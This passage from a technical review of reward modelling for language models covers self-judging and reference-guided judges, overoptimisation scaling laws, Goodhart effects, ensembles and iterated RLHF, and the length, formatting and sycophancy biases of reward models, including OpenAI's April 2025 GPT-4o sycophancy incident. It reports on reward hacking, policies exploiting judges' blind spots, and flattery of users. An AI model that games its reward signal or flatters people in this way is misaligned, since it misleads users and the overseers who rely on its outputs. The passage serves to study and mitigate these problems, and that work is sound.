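The first stage trains the reward model. The policy writes 16 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems whose answers are too complex for a rule-based checker, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labels each solution right or wrong. This produced 18,774 examples, balanced between the two labels. A 32-billion-parameter model reads one solution at a time, reasons about it and outputs 1 or 0. It trains with GRPO and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. In the second stage, the policy trains with GRPO, using this model's verdicts as rewards, without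 reference answers. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions. "Prompted" models received instructions for judging but were not trained to judge.

| Reward model | Type | Parameters | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 35.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | scalar | 8 billion | 36.0% |
| AceMath | scalar | 7 billion | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1, prompted | generative | 8 billion | 35.7% |
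| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | generative | 1.7 billion | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | generative | 120 billion | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | generative | 32 billion | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | generative | 32 billion | 43.4% |

The policy gained more from judging its own solutions than from scalar models more than four times its size, so size doesn't explain the difference between the two types. But writing text before the score was not enough by itself, because the Llama judge did no better than the scalar models. A judge that reasons well can rework a math problem while it checks the solution, which a scalar head cannot do.

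Whitehouse and colleagues identify two conditions for success, the first being that the reward model must be stronger than the policy. The same training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on held-out solutions from 70.3% to 81.1%, but left the 1.7-billion-parameter judge at about 57%. A policy trained on the smaller judge's verdicts scored 37.8%, a point lower than one trained on the verdicts of that judge before its training.

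The second condition is that the reward model must train on the policy's own outputs. The policy reached 41.1% when the 32-billion-parameter judge was trained on solutions from a Llama model, and 40.4% when it was trained on solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B. Both scores are below the 41.9% the policy reached with the untrained judge, although each trained judge had become better at judging the kind of solutions it was trained on.

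For open-ended chat, the team instead used the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy, as a judge that scored each of two answers from 0 to 10. Training with this judge raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% for training with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model. On creative writing, the self-judged policy won 14.7% of comparisons, slightly fewer than the 15.8% with another scalar model, Athene. When the policy answered without a chain of thought, the self-judge had a larger lead on AlpacaEval, with 41.4% against 37.7% for the better scalar model.

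The advantage was therefore smaller and less consistent in chat than in mathematics. Only the mathematics experiments support the two conditions. In chat, a judge with no special training and no stronger than the policy produced a clear gain.

### Giving the judge a reference

In Step 3.5 Flash, the policy's answer has to beat the reference. A reference can also help a judge compare two other answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues tested this second use in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (ICLR 2026).

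Eleven open models judged pairs of answers from five datasets with human preference labels. With a standard prompt and no reference, they agreed with people 72.3% of the time on average. Adding a GPT-4o answer as a reference, with little guidance on using it, raised agreement to 74.0%. Agreement reached 79.1% with the study's own prompt, which had the judges check facts against the reference and mark down material that went beyond it. A carefully written prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so the reference accounts for about 5 points of the gain.

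The weaker judges improved most. Llama-3-8B's judgments matched people's 60.1% of the time with the standard prompt, 72.3% with the better prompt, and 77.5% when a reference was added to the better prompt. For Llama-3.1-70B, the reference added 0.3 points. GPT-4o was stronger than any of the judges, so the reference mainly supplied knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

Shi and colleagues then used these judges for training. They had DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 prompts, which cost about $40, and trained two models on these references with SFT. Each model then wrote five new answers per prompt and compared all ten pairs itself, with access to the reference. The best and worst answers became a preference pair for DPO. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval scores and scores on Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model to compare answers with GPT-4's but has harder prompts.

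| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with self-judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with self-judge and reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
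| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

SFT brought the largest gain in three of the four columns. The self-judge then added much more than ROUGE did with the same references, and showing it the reference added another 2.3 to 5.6 points. The result matched ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model, without preference labels. The reference-guided judge still beat the reference-free one when the references came from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

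The benefit was largest in coding and mathematics, where a reference can expose an error, and smaller for Qwen on creative tasks. Both benchmarks rely on judge models, which may share preferences with the judges used in training. DPO used one fixed set of pairs, whereas in online reinforcement learning the policy would have many more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Costs and failures of comparison

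A judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and combine the results, which doubles the number of judgements. Whitehouse and colleagues measured the benefit of the extra judgements in chat training, with eight outputs per prompt. The pivot method compares each output with one randomly chosen output from the same group.

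| Judging method | Judgements per prompt | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pairs with a pivot, both orders | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All groups of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

Judging all pairs took seven times as many judgements as scoring outputs one at a time, and raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.8 points. Each judgement can involve a long chain of reasoning, so calculating the reward can take more compute than generating the outputs. Using fixed references saves some compute. Zhao and colleagues generated all the opponents' answers before training and looked them up when needed.

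A single judge's verdicts can also be *intransitive*, forming the kind of cycle that a group of labellers can produce. If the judge compares every pair in a cycle of three answers, each answer wins once, and the policy learns nothing from them. A knockout tournament hides the cycle. One answer goes straight to the final and, because of the cycle, always wins, so the draw decides which answer the policy learns to imitate. Comparing every answer with a single fixed reference avoids cycles, but a different reference might produce a different ranking.

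Judges that reason before scoring can also reward empty text. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues reported that language models checking answers against a reference often accepted responses containing only a phrase such as "Thought process:" or even a single colon. Such a response is less likely to win a direct comparison with a good fixed reference, because the judge has to prefer it to a real answer. In a tournament between samples, it only has to beat the policy's other outputs, so one such response will still rank first if they all degenerate in the same way.

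## How optimising a reward model too far lowers real quality

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, optimising against the reward model improved the summaries only up to a point. Training past that point is called *overoptimisation*. Finding that point with human labels is very expensive because people have to judge outputs at many stages of many training runs, so most research on overoptimisation uses a large reward model in place of people.

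### A gold standard that costs nothing to ask

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

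One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the answer's gold score was 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the curves become smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

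The set-up measures how far a small reward model's scores differ from a large one's. It doesn't measure how far the large model's scores differ from human judgements, so it may understate how much over-optimisation lowers real quality.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is a natural scale. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an output's score under the starting policy follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in average score is σ√(2 × KL), which is proportional to d.

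For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so no one has to measure it. (Strictly, the formula gives an upper bound.) The curves that fitted the gold reward were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. A larger α makes the initial gain steeper, and a larger β makes the decline earlier and sharper.

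The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. The gain is used up at d = α/β, twice as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the law gives these values:

| d | KL in nats | n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

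In this example, choosing the highest-scoring of 22,000 outputs gives no better real quality than choosing the highest-scoring of six. But a developer would have to draw 24 million samples per prompt to lose the whole gain, so the compute required gives best-of-n some protection against over-optimisation.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats, and only the length of training keeps a policy from going that far.

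Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data better than the alternatives. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also a much larger KL before that reward fell again. KL is therefore useful for comparing stages of one method but misleading for comparing methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same inefficiency when they computed the highest reward attainable at each KL value for two tasks, summarisation and safety. Best-of-n came close to that limit throughout, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good settings.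 At the highest KL values, best-of-n needed nearly 10,000 samples per prompt, which is impractical for a deployed system.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies moved the peak further out and raised it. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on 1/β, so a small drop in β moves it a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to one third would move the peak from 20 nats to about 55 and raise it from 1.8 to 2.5.

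More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through them, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

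Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation, although the comparison covered only two sizes. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This is surprising because a stronger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner.

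The KL penalty did not move the peak in gold reward either. Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without one. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold reward at any given KL stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop changing earlier, which a developer could also have achieved by stopping training. The proxy reward at a given KL was higher with a penalty, so the gap between the two scores widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

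### Why noise alone cannot cause a decline

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which Goodhart's law can operate, and Gao and colleagues use their scheme to interpret the curves. *Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Among outputs with proxy reward c, the average gold reward is

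c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is 0.75. Outputs with a proxy reward of 4 then have an average gold reward of 3, and outputs with a proxy reward of 8 have an average of 6. The proxy overestimates the gold reward of these outputs because selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for noise that happens to be positive. But the fraction is always positive, so with noise of this kind, a higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average, though the gold reward rises by less.

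Real quality declines only if the reward model's errors depend on the output. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the relationship between proxy and gold reward no longer holds. Gao and colleagues expect this to account for most of the β term, and regressional effects to lower α. They do not directly test whether the effects divide this way.

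*Causal* Goodhart arises when the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers are often long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao et al. thought their models were too weak to do that, and cautioned that their scaling laws might break down for models capable of it.

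### When a KL penalty fails

A penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether it can do this depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve.

Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². A new policy could produce rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, instead of one in a million, and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would be higher by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only about 0.08 nats. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Policies like these can make the average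 reward arbitrarily large while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the chance of a reward above t were instead exp(−t), a light tail, the two example policies would each have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

The result is "catastrophic" if the extreme rewards come from errors. When the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, some policies achieve enormous proxy rewards with almost no KL divergence, but their quality is no better than at the start. The proof does not require error and quality to be independent, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence.

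They also proved that weakening the penalty raises quality indefinitely if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. In Gao and colleagues' curves, quality eventually falls, so at least one of these assumptions presumably fails in practice. Independence is the most likely to fail, since a reward model's errors are not spread evenly over good and bad text.

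Heavy tails do not seem to be the problem at present. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found in 1% of outputs would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

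Even with light tails, the choice of penalty matters a great deal. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective is exponential in the proxy reward. Because the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, Monteiro Paes and colleagues can separate out the factor due to the error. They find that the damage from a fixed error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

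Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO and similar methods, known as *direct alignment algorithms*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

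For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so these data confirm the rise and fall but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

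Model size did matter here. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO. This need not contradict the earlier finding about policy size, because in direct alignment the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so enlarging it improves the proxy as well.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss leaving too much undetermined. The loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen output changes relative to that of the rejected one. Both probabilities often fall during training, and the lost probability must go to other outputs, including ones no labeller has compared.

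### Measurements on newer models

The 2022 experiments found no clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M outputs is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average, and the comparisons give no information about outputs they don't include. They therefore can't guide optimisation beyond a KL of about log M. The full formula also reduces M to allow for comparisons that are irrelevant to the prompt. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the achievable gain rises by only about 41%. Each tenfold increase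 in comparisons raises the KL limit by about 2.3 nats.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so growth is clearly slow, but the data barely distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. With noisy labels, log M fitted this proxy marginally better. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better in the tests without noise.

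The team tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled outputs that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, but trained no policies. PPO and GRPO fall far short of that ideal, so even if the ceiling is right, actual training runs may stop well below it.

The most recent evidence on trained policies comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3 policies to write stories using an online form of DPO, in which a generative reward model repeatedly chooses between two new outputs. A 32-billion-parameter judge model trained on Reddit votes was the gold standard, and they used it to give the policies Elo ratings.

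Overoptimisation still occurred when a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on the verdicts of a reasoning judge of the same size. The policy reached 803 points and then fell to 501 by the end of training. On the usual Elo scale, a 302-point drop means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's stories to the final version's about 85% of the time.

Larger proxies helped again, even when larger than the policy. With judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. (These ratings come from a different set of comparisons, so they are not comparable with the 803.) The trend was less regular for reasoning judges.

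The results on policy size differ more from those of 2022. Under a reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Stronger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. The larger policies may also have changed more with each step, a difference that Raychev and colleagues did not separate out because they located the peaks by training step.

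They also found that too strong a penalty can reduce quality more than it protects it. As they lowered the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, though not at every step. This fits the view of the penalty as a form of early stopping, which is useful only once quality would otherwise start to decline.

### Ensembles

Reward models can be combined like the translation metrics described earlier. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three methods of combining their scores. The table applies these methods to two invented outputs scored by three models.

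| Output | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The mean still favours A, because one model's error is large enough to outweigh the others. The two conservative rules favour B.

A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, and in some experiments the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, gold reward did not decline with the conservative rules, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single model on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced the decline but did not remove it until the team added a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed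 a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid the decline, which noticeably reduced its performance.

Results on human labels were less favourable. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 T5 reward models, using five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining runs. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but their scores for the outputs of optimised policies differed, most of all between models from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest of these models, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members came from different runs.

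Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. In some cases every member overrated the same surface features, and the policy exploited those errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain this mathematically. Averaging n reward models shrinks their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n but does not shrink an error they all share. As the ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that the shared error favours.

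Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models means little if the models' zero points differ. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a loss term that pulls the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less compute than running several large reward models. It uses a single network with three scalar heads, which did about as well as three separate models in PPO. But the proxy and gold models both came from the OPT family, so the test could easily miss errors common to the whole family. In the experiments on human labels, ensembles of models with the same pretraining were the weaker kind, and heads on one network share even more than those models do.

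### Shaping the reward

Reward shaping transforms the score before training uses it. The simplest version caps the score, for example by passing it through the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model, so that no output can score above 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, because rare outputs can no longer have huge rewards. The cap has to apply to each output. If training caps only the average reward, a policy can still reach the cap through a few extreme outputs while barely increasing its KL divergence, which makes the catastrophic case possible again.

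A ceiling on the reward does much less against ordinary overoptimisation. Squashing the scores to fit under it leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n still selects the same outputs, including the overrated ones. In reinforcement learning, squashing narrows the gaps between high-scoring outputs, which weakens the incentive to push scores even higher, but an overrated output still scores above a better one.

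Shaping can also target a known flaw. Rafailov and colleagues tried correcting for length in direct alignment. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but it did not prevent the decline in quality and may have worsened it.

### Refreshing the reward model

The most direct answer to extremal Goodhart is to collect new labels on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model before going further. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law would imply. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds and the law starts afresh in each, the total is k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which simplifies to

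R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit over a single round is βd log k. The peak also moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best possible gain. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Refreshing also doesn't change α, so it doesn't reduce the losses from plain noise.

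In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL, and proxy reward tracked it much more closely. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

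Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the newest data, or a sample of constant size, was less effective. When the proxies had 70 million parameters, combining the old reward models into an ensemble was not clearly better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter proxies, ensembles did almost as well as pooling the data.

The starting point for each round mattered just as much. Restarting from the original SFT model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the damage from earlier training, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a better reward model. The formula for k rounds also assumes that each round continues from the last, but that each stops before the decline. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round,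 which was long enough to overoptimise.

Fresh labels correct only the errors the labeller can detect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. This can't happen in the simulated experiments, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. With human or AI labellers, an output that fools the labeller enters the next round's data as a good example.

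## Length, flattery and formatting biases in reward models

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones in its training data, whether or not it relates to quality. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that labellers chose the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project. A reward model based only on length would fit those labels best by scoring the longer answer 0.23 points higher. With the paper's KL coefficient of 0.04, the best policy for this reward greatly amplifies the labellers' slight preference, making the longer of two answers that were equally likely before training about 300 times as likely as the shorter.

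### Length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies with PPO on three kinds of preference data. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an output's length was to a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT.

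| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | labellers | upvotes | AI-generated |
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

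On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack Exchange, where the SFT answers were already close to the length limit. A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets.

The win rates came from language models imitating human judges, which may themselves favour long answers, but that bias does not fully explain the result. The longest of eight SFT outputs won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these outputs were longer than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. The experiment still shows that the learned rewards added little beyond length.

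The length bias came mainly from the reward models. They never made confident predictions on most training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer.

Recent reward models show less length bias. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The highest-scoring answer was the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

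In some reward models, the length bias has reversed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. An older model barely distinguished the correct solution from the incorrect one until padding made the correct one longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias, chose the incorrect solution more often when the correct one was padded.

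### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether it comes from preference labels. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression on these features predicted the labellers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

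"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The brief corrections gave no explanation, which may account for part of this result. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the truthful answer, though less reliably for harder misconceptions.

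Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers per misconception from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer with the highest reward was sycophantic about 75% of the time, while selecting answers with a perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%. In another best-of-n test, which used an ordinary policy, selecting with the same reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes increased, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

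Two papers from November 2026 suggest that preference labels play a smaller role in sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used models' internal representations of sycophancy to score their training data. Preference data scored consistently higher than SFT data only for the model OLMo 3. Labels are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy, but a small average difference in them can still have a large effect after optimisation, as it did with length.

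### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

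OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

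A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer gets the higher total reward, 1.10 to 1.05. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer does, 1.14 to 1.12.

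Thumbs ratings are probably more prone to this problem than paid comparisons. The rater often holds the belief in question and usually sees only one answer, whereas the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment judged someone else's misconception with a correction beside it.

OpenAI released the model after good results in automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs ratings among other things, so this one shared a weakness with the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

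OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI was more cautious about the cause in its later account, which called the explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements of each change's contribution.

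### Lists, jargon and confident tone

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how far reward models and people diverge on style. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Some of the sycophantic versions began with a stock opening such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Four reward models scored both versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

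The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Random choices would differ half the time. For lists, the choices differed in only about 15% of cases. The reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred lists too. A strong preference for formatting is therefore not by itself evidence that a reward model is wrong, although it can still lead a policy to use lists where prose would work better.

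The training data contained weaker versions of the same tendencies. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Language models acting as judges also favored sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

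Tone can affect a reward model's choice more than correctness does. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking them over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every reward model favoured the one without the hedge, so training on these scores rewards a policy for hiding its uncertainty.

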